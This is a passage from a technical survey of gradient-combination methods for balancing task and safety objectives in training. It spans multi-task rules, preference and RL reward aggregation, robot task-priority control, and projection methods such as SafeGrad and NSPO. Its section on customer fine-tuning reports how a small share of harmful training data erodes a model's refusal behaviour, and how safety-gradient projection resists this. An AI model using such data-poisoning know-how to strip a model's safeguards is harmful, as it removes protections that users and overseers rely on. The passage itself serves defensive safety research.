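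Yu and colleagues, who introduced PCGrad, hypothesised that training slows down badly when three conditions occur together: gradients conflict, they differ greatly in length, and the total loss has high curvature. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) summarises this hypothesis as a "tragic triad".

A training run may succeed even if some steps hurt safety. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that the summed gradient can oppose one of its components and still have the usual convergence guarantees of gradient descent, because each step lowers the total loss. The safety loss may rise for a while and fall later.

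### Three rules for choosing the step

PCGrad removes from each signal the component that opposes the other. In the example, this turns the signals into (1.08, 1.44) and (0, 0.6), which add to (1.08, 2.04). With two conflicting objectives, the progress on each is its squared gradient length times $\sin^2\psi$, where $\psi$ is the angle between the gradients. Both objectives therefore gain unless their gradients are exactly opposed, but the one with the longer gradient gains more.

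The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) takes as its step the shortest vector of the form $\alpha g_{\text{task}}+(1-\alpha)g_{\text{safe}}$ with $0\le\alpha\le1$. If we draw both signals as arrows from the origin, this vector runs from the origin to the nearest point on the segment that joins their tips. When that point lies between the tips, the vector is perpendicular to the segment and so has the same inner product with both signals. In the example, $\alpha$ is about 0.23 and the step is about (0.073, 0.462).

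CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) chooses an update within a distance $c\,\|g_0\|$ of the average signal $g_0$, with $0\le c<1$, that maximizes progress on the objective that improves least. Here $g_0=(1.1,0.3)$ and safety is that objective, so CAGrad moves from $g_0$ in the direction of $g_{\text{safe}}$ as far as $c$ allows. The resulting update improves safety only if $c$ exceeds about 0.61.

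| Rule | Step | Task progress | Safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2.2, 0.6) | 6.60 | −1.40 |
| PCGrad | (1.08, 2.04) | 3.24 | 0.36 |
| MGDA | (0.073, 0.462) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.5$ | (0.64, 0.64) | 1.93 | −0.13 |
| CAGrad, $c=0.8$ | (0.37, 0.85) | 1.11 | 0.21 |

The learning rate rescales every step, so the signs in the table and the ratio between the last two columns matter more than the sizes of the entries.

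Each of these steps is also a weighted sum of the gradients, as *MAdam* (2026) shows for all three rules. In the example, PCGrad gives the task 27 percent of the total weight and MGDA gives it 23 percent. These weights are within the range that helps both objectives.

MGDA gives more weight to objectives with short gradients. Safety receives 77 percent of the weight in the example, and it would receive 97 percent if the task gradient were ten times as long. A short gradient may only mean that an objective has almost converged. Rescaling all gradients to length 1 is a common remedy, but *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) points out that this treats finished and unfinished objectives alike. Its rule computes the weights from gradients divided by their losses, then applies those weights to the original gradients. *CoCoA* (2026), which adapts language models to cultural contexts, corrects PCGrad in a similar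 way, so that the objective farther from its target keeps more of its original direction.

### Stopping at a poor point

A point is Pareto stationary when no small step improves every objective. This happens exactly when some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. With two objectives, the gradients must point in exactly opposite directions, or one of them must be zero. Gradients can conflict without meeting this condition, as the example with a step that helps both objectives shows.

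Pareto stationarity also differs from being a local minimum of a weighted sum. Suppose a policy has a single parameter $x$, with the losses

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}=\tfrac14x^2,\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{safe}}=1-\cos x.$$

At $x=0$ both losses reach their minimum of zero. But between $x=\pi$ and $x=2\pi$, the task signal points left and the safety signal points right, so every point in that interval is Pareto stationary. If training starts at $x=4$, where the losses are 4 and 1.65, MGDA and PCGrad both compute a zero step and stop there.

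The unweighted sum has no equilibrium in that interval. Training on it from $x=4$ moves $x$ left, and the safety loss rises from 1.65 to 2 before both losses fall to zero. If the designer triples the safety weight, the sum acquires a local minimum near $x=5.23$, and training from $x=4$ ends there. Changing the weights can change the sum's local minima but not which points are Pareto stationary. Every equilibrium of a sum with positive weights is Pareto stationary, but MGDA can also stop at many other points.

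CAGrad avoids this weakness because its correction is always shorter than the average signal and so cannot cancel it. The step is zero only where the average is zero. At $x=4$, CAGrad would move left, but more slowly than the plain average. According to the survey *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning* (2025), CAGrad is the same as equal weighting at $c=0$ and approaches MGDA as $c$ grows without limit.

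In a large network trained on random batches, two gradients almost never point in exactly opposite directions, so training is more likely to slow down near a Pareto stationary point than to stop. The slowdown looks the same whether the point is a good compromise or a poor one.

### Are tuned weights enough?

In 2022 two groups compared these rules with ordinary weighted sums and found no advantage. Kurin and colleagues minimised the unweighted sum of the losses and added standard regularisation, such as early stopping and dropout, to limit overfitting. No specialised rule consistently beat this sum in image classification, including a face dataset with 40 labels, or in reinforcement learning. They suggest that the rules work partly as regularisers, which would explain why the rules had looked better than unregularised baselines. The rules also take more computation, since most need a separate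 gradient for every task.

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained networks to translate English into two languages at once. They varied the share of each language in the training data, which amounts to varying the weights on the two losses, and plotted the resulting trade-off curve. PCGrad, MGDA and three other methods all reached points on that curve, and none improved on it. In most runs the weights that PCGrad and MGDA computed barely moved, so these methods behaved much like fixed weights. With French and Romanian, a weighted sum with shares near 0.3 and 0.7 generalised best for both languages, while the specialised methods set nearly equal weights and did much worse.

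Xin and colleagues also explain how earlier papers could have found gains. Testing only three widely spaced learning rates changed the results six to seven times as much as changing the random seed did, so a new method can appear better because its learning rate happened to suit it. MGDA also slowed training from 11.5 to 4.8 steps per second. A network four times as deep, trained with a weighted sum, ran at 5.5 steps per second and improved both translations.

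The theoretical case against fixed weights is that minimizing a weighted sum can miss points on the trade-off curve unless every loss is convex. If every loss is convex, some choice of weights reaches each point. Suppose three policies have task and safety losses of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6). None is better than another on both losses. But for any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two has a weighted total of at most 0.5, while the third always has 0.6, so no weighted sum selects the balanced policy.

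This alone does not justify changing the gradients. Minimising the larger of the two losses selects the balanced policy, and the 2025 survey describes a smooth version of this method, smooth Tchebycheff scalarization. CAGrad, by contrast, stops only where the average loss has an equilibrium. If a system can choose between the first two policies at random, its average losses are (0.5, 0.5), both lower than the balanced policy's. The missing points therefore matter most when a single policy has to behave consistently.

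According to the survey, methods that balance gradients usually outperform methods that balance losses. This claim is weaker than it may seem, because the 2022 studies compared them with carefully tuned sums. Newer experiments have found gains on language models. In *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution*, Hoang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on 1,630 examples translated into eight languages. The gradients of different languages often conflicted in one Llama model but mostly agreed in a Qwen model with stronger multilingual skills. Conflicts were concentrated in certain layers, often the earliest or the latest.

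They therefore applied PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad separately to each bucket, a block of parameters that the training software already processes as a unit. On the training languages, every version beat fine-tuning with balanced data by 0.8 to 1.8 points on average. On five other languages, the gain was 0.9 to 2.7 points.

The baselines did not include a sweep over language weights, so tuned weights may do as well. Part of MGDA's gain came from reducing the performance lost in fine-tuning. The smaller Qwen model averaged 71.2 points on the five unseen languages before fine-tuning, 68.1 after balanced fine-tuning and 70.8 with MGDA. This fits Kurin and colleagues' view that rules like MGDA act as regularisers.

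Applying MGDA to each bucket separately also creates new stopping points. Suppose there are two buckets with one parameter each, and the task and safety signals are 2 and −1 in the first and −1 and 2 in the second. The signals oppose each other within each bucket, so the bucketwise MGDA step is zero, even though increasing both parameters by the same amount would improve both objectives. Hoang and colleagues prove that bucketwise MGDA stops exactly where every bucket is stationary on its own. Every Pareto optimal point meets this condition, but so do some worse points.

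### Conflict-averse preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, measured against a fixed reference model. With two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, each pair has two labels and produces two losses.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li et al., 2026) combines these losses with a modified CAGrad in a method called RACO. The user chooses the weights $w_i$, and the weighted gradient replaces the average. CAGrad then computes a correction with its own weights $p_i$. This correction may favour an objective with a small $w_i$ so strongly that it undoes the user's choice. RACO therefore caps each $p_i$ at $w_i$ before rescaling the correction to its usual length.

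For example, if the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's are 0.3 and 0.7, clipping changes CAGrad's weights to 0.3 and 0.2, so the less important objective's share of the correction falls from 70 to 40 percent. Clipping has no effect when CAGrad puts all the weight on one objective, because the rescaling restores the original correction. Chen and colleagues prove that, with two objectives, clipping never weakens, and often strengthens, the guaranteed decrease of the weighted loss in each step.

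The first experiment trained models to write summaries that were both good and short. In 60 percent of the dataset's 92,858 pairs, people preferred the longer summary, so the labels for quality and brevity conflicted. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, both an earlier method called AMoPO and a weighted sum of the DPO losses generally improved the more heavily weighted objective at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. Over five settings of the weights, RACO had the best trade-off curve for both models tested.

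Chen and colleagues measure success on each objective by averaging a score between 0 and 1 that rises with the model's preference for the winning summary. When the two objectives label a pair in opposite ways, their scores add up to 1, so one can rise only if the other falls. A joint gain in both averages must therefore come from the pairs where the objectives agree. RACO can learn more from those pairs, but it does not resolve the disagreement about a single pair of summaries.

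In the second experiment, on helpful and harmless answers, GPT-5.1 judged the responses and gave priority to harmlessness. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.8, RACO won 53 to 77 percent of comparisons against the two baselines on all four models. At lower weights, several win rates were below 50 percent, including one of 43 percent. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the judge's emphasis on harmlessness, since the baselines' answers in those settings were slightly more harmless but much less helpful.

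These results are stronger evidence than Hoang and colleagues' for a benefit beyond what fixed weights achieve, because the baselines also ran at several weights. But RACO has an additional setting, $c$, which Chen and colleagues tuned separately for each model family, to values between 0.4 and 0.8. Their convergence theorem shows that every limit point of RACO is an equilibrium of the same weighted loss that the simpler baseline descends, so any lasting advantage must come from reaching a better equilibrium or making better progress before training ends.

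### Allowing temporary losses

Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Compromise* that methods that strictly avoid conflict stagnate. They say that reaching a better compromise often requires one objective to get worse for a time, as the safety loss did on the way from $x=4$ to $x=0$. Their method, Pareto-Lenient Consensus, allows this when the other objectives gain enough.

It works on advantages, which measure how much better or worse than expected a generated token turned out for each objective. If the advantage $A_k$ of objective $k$ is negative while the weighted advantage $S$ of the others is positive, the method multiplies $A_k$ by

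$$m=\frac{2}{1+e^{S/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ sets how quickly the penalty disappears. At $S=0$ the penalty counts in full, and for large $S$ it vanishes. The training algorithm then uses the weighted sum of the adjusted advantages.

Since $S$ leaves out $A_k$, the size of a penalty does not affect whether the method shrinks it. With two equally weighted objectives, suppose a token has an advantage of 0.2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness. The ordinary weighted sum is −0.4, so training discourages the token. With $\tau=0.05$, one of the best settings in the experiments, the harm penalty shrinks to 4 percent of its size, the sum becomes 0.08, and training encourages the token.

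The method also cannot reliably detect a valley. Tan and colleagues call a Pareto stationary point a trap if a small step that hurts one objective would substantially improve the others. With two objectives, this includes every point where the gradients are opposed and not close to zero, even if the point is a genuine compromise. For example, if the objectives have quadratic losses with minima at $x=0$ and $x=1$, then $x=0.5$ is an optimal balance, but it counts as a trap under this definition. A robot that computes only the gradient at its position has the same difficulty.

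The method nonetheless did well on both objectives in experiments. Tan and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with equal weights for helpfulness and harmlessness, and another language model scored the answers. Pareto-Lenient Consensus averaged 7.49, and GAPO, a method based on MGDA, averaged 7.03. Harmlessness rose from 8.87 to 9.28, so the excused penalties did not make answers more harmful on average. GAPO is not a very demanding baseline here, since a model trained on only one of the two rewards scored higher, at 7.13.

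Without the adjustment, the method becomes a weighted sum, and the rewards levelled off lower. This supports the adjustment but does not show that the weighted sum had reached a trap, because rewards can plateau for reasons other than cancelling gradients. Results also varied irregularly with the temperature $\tau$. In a test with humour and helpfulness, the combined reward was 2.72 at $\tau=0.05$, 1.66 at 0.5, 2.38 at 1 and 1.77 at 5. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the leniency may stay active for long periods in noisy training, although their convergence proof requires it to fade.

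### Reward and safety in reinforcement learning

PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad treat all objectives alike. *Not All Objectives Are Born Equal* (2026) notes that swapping the labels of two objectives leaves each method's update unchanged, so none of them can give safety priority. Safe reinforcement learning usually needs that priority, and its methods have added it in different ways.

PCRPO (2024), the method mentioned earlier that switches softly between reward and safety, also projects the two gradients when they conflict and combines the results with equal weights. Hao and colleagues point out that its guarantee covers only the sum of the objectives. Their method, CCPO, weights each projected gradient by the length of the other original gradient, which keeps the longer one from dominating. With exact gradients and small enough steps, every update during a conflict then improves both reward and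 safety, whatever the angle between the gradients. If the gradients are almost exactly opposed, CCPO follows the safety gradient alone, giving up reward to reduce risk where MGDA would stop.

In a simulated emergency-braking task, CCPO stayed safe for every starting state tested and came within 1.05 percent of the optimum on average. CCPO also includes a new estimate of long-term risk, so this result does not measure the benefit of projection alone.

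*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) applies the idea to actions instead of parameters. Its algorithm, COX-Q, shifts the actions the policy tries during training. While the predicted cost is within its limit, the shift follows the reward gradient alone. Above the limit, the algorithm starts from the usual multiplier-weighted combination of the reward and cost gradients and finds the closest direction that, to first order, neither lowers the predicted reward nor raises the predicted cost. Li, Kooij and Spaan call this step Policy-MGDA, although it chooses the nearest such direction rather than the shortest combination of the gradients.

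The table compares COX-Q in simulated driving with a version of ORAC, an earlier method that also explores optimistically but does not resolve conflicts. Each scenario had 2,000 test episodes. Unsafe events are collisions and departures from the road during training.

| Scenario | Method | Test collisions | Test timeouts | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | ORAC | 97 | 887 | 3,215 |
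| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 0 | 1,665 |
| Intersection | ORAC | 18 | 12 | 3,589 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 0 | 1,123 |
| T-junction | ORAC | 28 | 86 | 3,837 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 5 | 1,794 |

The largest difference is in timeouts, episodes in which the car did not reach its goal within 60 seconds. In the overtaking scenario, ORAC's car timed out in 44 percent of episodes and COX-Q's never did, but both had about the same number of collisions. Resolving the conflict thus seems to have prevented excessive caution more than crashes. However, each method had only one training run, and CAL, a method that does not explore optimistically, had fewer unsafe events in training than COX-Q in all three scenarios.

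The driving task had a cost limit close to zero, so the policy stayed above it and conflicts were frequent. In navigation tasks with scattered hazards, COX-Q detected a conflict in fewer than 10 percent of early training steps, and in fewer than 2 percent in one task. Resolving conflicts made little difference in these navigation tasks. Li and colleagues identify a different bottleneck there, which is that the policy underestimated costs because it rarely encountered them.

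### Information lost before the gradient

All the methods so far start from separate gradients or advantages. Many language models instead learn from the sum of several rewards, and summing can discard information that no later rule can recover.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, generates a group of responses to each prompt. It adds up each response's rewards, subtracts the group's average total and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that response.

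*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two responses, each scored on two rewards that are either 0 or 1. If the responses' total rewards are 0 and 1, their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the totals are 0 and 2, so a response that meets both criteria receives no more credit than one that meets a single criterion.

GDPO normalises each reward within the group before adding the results. Totals of 0 and 1 still give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, but totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41. GDPO then normalises again over the whole batch so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards.

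GDPO only partly fixes this problem. Liu and colleagues give the example of three responses with rewards of (1, 1, 0) on one criterion and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each response's total is 1, so GRPO's advantages are all zero. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO's would not be, but with equal weights the two normalised rewards are exact opposites, so GDPO's advantages are zero too. GDPO preserves how many criteria a response meets, but it still adds the rewards into one number, so directly opposed rewards cancel.

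Dropping the division by the standard deviation would also distinguish totals of 1 and 2. Liu and colleagues tried this on a tool-calling task, but the resulting models never produced the required format in any of five runs. The next table compares GRPO and GDPO on that task and on AIME, a mathematics competition for which the models had to keep their answers under 4,000 tokens.

| Model and test | Measure (%) | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
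|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calling | Accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, tool calling | Correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B, AIME | Too long | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B, AIME | Too long | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |

GDPO is better in every row, but on AIME both algorithms made answers shorter and less accurate. The smaller DeepSeek model learned to keep its answers short within about 100 steps, while its training accuracy fell. Brevity is much easier to learn than mathematics, so the length reward dominated early training even with equal weights. For the 7B model, reducing that reward's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

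Liu and colleagues got better results by changing the reward so that a short answer earned credit for brevity only if it was also correct. This put correctness first, which the weights had failed to do. With GDPO, the 7B model's accuracy then rose to 57.7 percent, above its level before training, and 12.3 percent of its answers were too long. With GRPO, accuracy was 53.3 percent and 29.2 percent of answers were too long.

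Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) found smaller differences between the two algorithms in an independent comparison, *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens*. When they trained models to write database queries, GDPO's average accuracy exceeded GRPO's by 2.0 points for a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. On following instructions with many constraints, the gains were 0.3 and 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs.

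Zhai and colleagues identify another loss of information that GDPO doesn't fix. GDPO applies a response's advantage equally to all its tokens, so if a query has the right format but selects the wrong column, the credit and the penalty fall on the same tokens and partly cancel. Their method runs the model over each response with and without the information behind one reward, such as the error message from the database. It then gives more of that reward's advantage to the tokens where the model's predictions change most. Assigning rewards to the wrong tokens had caused some of the conflict between them, and the method raised accuracy on database queries by a further 1.3 and 1.6 points.

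## Keeping one objective's updates from undoing another

PCGrad, MGDA and CAGrad look for a compromise step that helps both objectives. A designer can instead rank the objectives and let the lower-ranked signal update the policy only in directions that don't affect the higher-ranked objective. The ranking resolves conflicts, so in principle nobody has to choose weights. But the lower-ranked objective can improve only if such directions exist.

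Robot engineers worked out this rule in the 1980s for arms with more joints than a task needs. Researchers have since applied it to language models, sometimes to keep new training data from making a model less safe, and sometimes to keep safety training from reducing its general ability.

### Arms with spare joints

The joint speeds $\dot q$ of a robot arm determine the velocity of its hand, $\dot x=J\dot q$, where the Jacobian matrix $J$ depends on the arm's posture. De Luca, in *Robots with kinematic redundancy*, calls a robot redundant for a task if it has more joints than the task has dimensions. An arm with seven joints has four extra if it only has to position its hand in space, but only one if it also has to control the hand's orientation.

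Maciejewski and Klein (1985), in *Obstacle Avoidance for Kinematically Redundant Manipulators in Dynamically Varying Environments*, use the spare joints to avoid collisions. A robot that sprays paint or welds a seam has to move its hand along an exact path, so the hand cannot swerve around an obstacle, but the elbow can. All joint speeds that keep the hand on its path have the form

$$\dot q=J^{\#}\dot x+Nz,\qquad N=I-J^{\#}J.$$

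The pseudoinverse $J^{\#}$ gives the smallest joint speeds that produce the required hand velocity, and $z$ can be any vector of joint speeds. The matrix $N$ projects $z$ into the null space of $J$, the set of joint motions that do not move the hand. Because $JJ^{\#}J=J$, the product $JN$ is zero, so $z$ has no effect on the hand.

To choose $z$, the controller finds the point on the arm closest to an obstacle and assigns it a velocity $\dot x_o$ directly away from the obstacle. If $J_o$ is that point's Jacobian, the joint speeds are

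$$\dot q=J^{\#}\dot x+(J_oN)^{\#}\big(\dot x_o-J_oJ^{\#}\dot x\big).$$

The bracketed term is the part of the assigned velocity that the hand's task does not already provide. The matrix $J_oN$ describes how the point can move while the hand stays on its path. Nakamura, Hanafusa and Yoshikawa (1987), in *Task-Priority Based Redundancy Control of Robot Manipulators*, call this principle task priority. They divide a job into ranked subtasks and carry out each with the freedom that the higher-ranked ones leave.

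For example, suppose a carriage runs along a rail and carries a telescopic boom with a tool at its tip. If $q_1$ is the carriage's position and $q_2$ the boom's length, the tool is at $q_1+q_2$, so $J=(1,1)$. The tool has to move right at speed 1, but the carriage has to move left at speed 1 to avoid an obstacle. The first term of the formula gives both joints a velocity of 0.5, which moves the carriage toward the obstacle. The second term adds −1.5 to the carriage's velocity and 1.5 to the boom's. The result, (−1, 2), meets both requirements because the boom extends fast enough to make up for the carriage's leftward motion.

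In Maciejewski and Klein's simulations, a seven-joint planar arm stayed on its path while avoiding a moving obstacle. A nine-joint arm spray-painted a car door while its inner links stayed clear of the door.

### When the spare directions run out

De Luca points out that the set of motions available to the next task shrinks at each level, because every task uses up some of the arm's freedom. The carriage and boom have only one spare direction, so a third task has no effect once obstacle avoidance has used it.

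Two tasks can also need nearly the same direction. Suppose the obstacle is near a section of the boom instead of the carriage, and that this section moves at speed $\dot q_1+c\,\dot q_2$, where $c$ is 0 at the carriage and 1 at the tip. The section has to move left at speed 1 while the tool moves right at speed 1. The formula then gives these speeds:

| $c$ | Carriage | Boom extension |
|---|---|---|
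| 0 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.9 | −19 | 20 |
| 0.99 | −199 | 200 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Close to the tip, the section and the tool move almost together, so moving them in opposite directions requires very high joint speeds. At the tip, the two demands contradict each other, but $J_oN$ and its pseudoinverse are both zero, so the obstacle-avoidance term in the formula also becomes zero. Maciejewski and Klein therefore note that the main danger is near such a point rather than at it.

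Engineers call the point an algorithmic singularity because it comes from combining the tasks, not from the arm itself. According to *Coordinated motion control of a wire arc additive manufacturing robotic system* (2025), it occurs when a combination of the rows of one task's Jacobian equals a combination of the rows of the other's.

An arm can also have singularities of its own, and Rudrasamudram and Malaichamee (2026) give full extension as an example in *Singularity Avoidance in Inverse Kinematics*. Near such a posture, small hand movements in some directions require very high joint speeds. At the posture itself, the arm may stall. Colomé and Torras, in *Closed-Loop Inverse Kinematics for Redundant Robots*, explain that this happens when the inverted Jacobian turns the remaining position error into zero joint motion. If a fully stretched arm has to pull its hand straight back, the inverted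 Jacobian gives zero joint motion, although the arm could make the movement by bending its elbow.

The usual remedy for excessive speeds is damping. If a unit of joint motion in some direction moves the controlled point by only $\sigma$, the pseudoinverse multiplies the demanded speed by $1/\sigma$. Damping replaces this factor with $\sigma/(\sigma^2+\lambda^2)$, which never exceeds $1/(2\lambda)$. In the example with $c=0.9$, damping the second term with $\lambda=0.1$ reduces the speeds from (−19, 20) to (−6, 7). This affects only the lower-ranked task. The tool still moves right at speed 1, but the threatened section now moves toward the obstacle at speed 0.3 instead of retreating.

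If the designer also damps the first pseudoinverse, $JN$ is no longer exactly zero, and the secondary task disturbs the hand. *Dexterous Control of an 11-DOF Redundant Robot for CT-Guided Needle Insertion* (2025) calls this disturbance negligible because it is proportional to $\lambda^2$ for small $\lambda$. That holds away from singularities, but in a direction where $\sigma=\lambda$, the projection removes only half of the disturbance. Colomé and Torras warn that a secondary task can cancel the primary one and leave the arm stuck. An exact projection prevents this because it makes the two parts of the joint motion perpendicular.

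The projection also holds only to first order, as *Bridging Discrete Planning and Continuous Execution for Redundant Robot* (2026) notes, so every finite step moves the hand slightly off its path. De Luca's controllers measure this error and add a proportional correction, which keeps small errors from accumulating.

Maciejewski and Klein's formula ranks the hand's path above collision avoidance, but some paths force the arm against an obstacle however the spare joints move. Their controller therefore stops following the path and puts collision avoidance first when the arm comes within a set distance of an obstacle.

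### Protecting safety from a user's data

In language models, the parameters take the place of the joints. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples in that data can undo the model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, rank safety above the customer's task. Each training step has three parts:

1. The program computes the signal $g_{\text{user}}$ from the customer's data and $g_{\text{safe}}$ from a small set of safety examples that the company trusts.
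2. If the two signals conflict, it removes from $g_{\text{user}}$ the component that opposes $g_{\text{safe}}$.
3. It adds $\rho\,g_{\text{safe}}$, with $\rho=1$ by default, and updates the model.

This is one half of PCGrad, since it changes only the customer's signal. To first order, such a plain gradient step never raises the safety loss, a KL divergence that measures how far the model's word probabilities on the safety prompts have moved from the original model's.

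Yi and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on 1,000 sentiment classification examples, after replacing some with harmful ones. They used 100 safety examples. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the customer's data, Lisa alternates between the two datasets, and PTST adds a safety instruction only after fine-tuning.

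| Harmful share of the data | Plain fine-tuning | SafeInstr | Lisa | PTST | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9 | 3.1 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| 10% | 51.0 | 16.7 | 26.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 |
| 25% | 53.8 | 37.5 | 44.5 | 19.7 | 4.2 |

Only SafeGrad stayed safe as the share of harmful data grew. Its accuracy on the customer's task averaged 93.7 percent, slightly below the 94.3 percent for plain fine-tuning. Its average rate of unsafe answers was also low for a Llama model (2.9 percent) and a Qwen model (5.8 percent).

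It is less clear how much of this protection comes from the projection. The cosine between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient was 0.02 for harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At a cosine of −0.05, the projection removes a component only 5 percent as long as the customer's gradient. Most of the gradient from the harmful examples is perpendicular to the safety gradient, so the projection leaves it unchanged.

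The choice of safety loss has a large effect. With 20 percent harmful data, replacing the KL divergence with ordinary training on refusals raised the rate of unsafe answers from 4.4 to 11.7 percent. With only ten safety examples, the same change raised it from 4.6 to 31.5 percent. Both comparisons kept the projection, so they do not measure what it adds.

The KL loss also helps to explain the result because it corrects the model only after it drifts. At the start of fine-tuning the model is identical to the original, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The first update therefore follows the customer's signal in full. Once the model drifts, $g_{\text{safe}}$ becomes nonzero and pulls it back, much as De Luca's correction returns the hand to its path. This feedback also compensates for another imprecision, which comes from the optimiser. Yi and colleagues train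 with AdamW, which rescales the update separately for each parameter, so the actual step is no longer exactly perpendicular to the safety gradient.

The protection takes extra computation, mostly because the original model has to run alongside the new one. Memory use multiplied by time was almost four times that of plain fine-tuning.

### Protecting general ability from safety training

Safety training can make a model worse at mathematics, factual questions or following instructions. Researchers call this loss the alignment tax and measure it by how much the training lowers a general score. Two recent methods are meant to avoid it by ranking general ability above safety as an objective.

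Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, call their method NSPO. It protects the outputs of the model's layers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 general examples from common-sense, mathematics and coding datasets through the model and collect the inputs to each layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. If an update $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K=0$, then

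$$(W+\Delta)K=WK,$$

so the layer's response to those inputs does not change. To find such updates, the program computes the eigenvectors of $KK^T$ and keeps those with eigenvalues near zero, which are directions that the general inputs hardly use. During safety training, it projects every gradient onto these directions.

For example, if all general inputs to a layer are multiples of (1, 0), training can change only the second column of $W$. Training can then change the response to a harmful prompt that produces the input (1, 1), but not to one that produces (1, 0), because ordinary prompts produce inputs in the same direction.

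If the null space were exact, the protection would hold for steps of any size, because the first layer's outputs would stay the same on the sampled examples, so the second layer would receive the same inputs, and so on through the model. But the examples contain far more words than a layer has input dimensions, so few eigenvalues, if any, are exactly zero. Niu and colleagues count a direction as free if its eigenvalue is at most 0.0005, which makes the protection approximate.

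They trained a Llama and a Qwen model with GRPO on 11,000 prompts, using a safety classifier as the reward. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The HarmBench and SORRY-Bench scores are the percentage of harmful requests that succeed, so lower is better, and the AlpacaEval score is a win rate for following instructions. DPO-S is DPO with safety labels, and W-DOOR and BFPO are earlier safety training methods.

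| Training | HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | MATH | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 41.9 | 74.8 | 94.4 |
| Safe RLHF | 32.3 | 38.0 | 44.6 | 57.0 |
| DPO-S | 18.3 | 40.9 | 74.3 | 94.5 |
| W-DOOR | 0.5 | 15.0 | 37.2 | 76.0 |
| BFPO | 11.3 | 34.3 | 74.6 | 95.2 |
| NSPO | 0.5 | 19.5 | 75.1 | 94.3 |

W-DOOR made the model about as safe as NSPO did but halved its score in mathematics. BFPO preserved general ability but improved safety much less. Only NSPO did well on both. On the Llama model, NSPO reduced the rate of successful attacks on HarmBench from 7.5 to 0.2 percent, and its largest loss on a general test was 2.9 points, on AlpacaEval.

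Since these methods differ in many ways, an ablation on the same algorithm is stronger evidence for the projection. GRPO normally includes a KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Without the penalty, safety improved but general ability fell. Adding it restored general ability but removed most of the safety gain. Replacing the penalty with the projection preserved both general ability and the safety gain. The projected updates moved the parameters farther than ordinary GRPO, which fits the idea that they use directions ordinary tasks don't use.

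OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), protects losses instead of layer outputs. It computes the gradient of the model's loss on 200 examples of helpful answers and on 200 of truthful ones, then removes from the safety gradient every component along these two reference gradients. SafeGrad removes a component only if it does harm, but OGPSA always removes it, so a safety update that would also have made the model more truthful loses that benefit. Because training changes the gradients, OGPSA recomputes the reference gradients every few steps.

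Sun and colleagues trained two models on 10,000 safety examples, first by imitating refusals and then with DPO. For comparison, they also mixed in 10,000 general examples, a common way to reduce the tax. StrongReject and WildChat measure resistance to harmful requests, IFEval instruction following, MMLU general knowledge, and SimpleQA accuracy on short factual questions. Higher is better in every column.

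| Model | Training | StrongReject | WildChat | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 44.8 | 16.0 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety only | 95.5 | 65.8 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | With general data | 73.2 | 35.2 | 56.9 | 70.9 | 3.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | OGPSA | 97.1 | 63.6 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.03 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 56.6 | 15.8 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.90 |
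| Llama 3.1 8B | Safety only | 99.9 | 59.4 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.28 |
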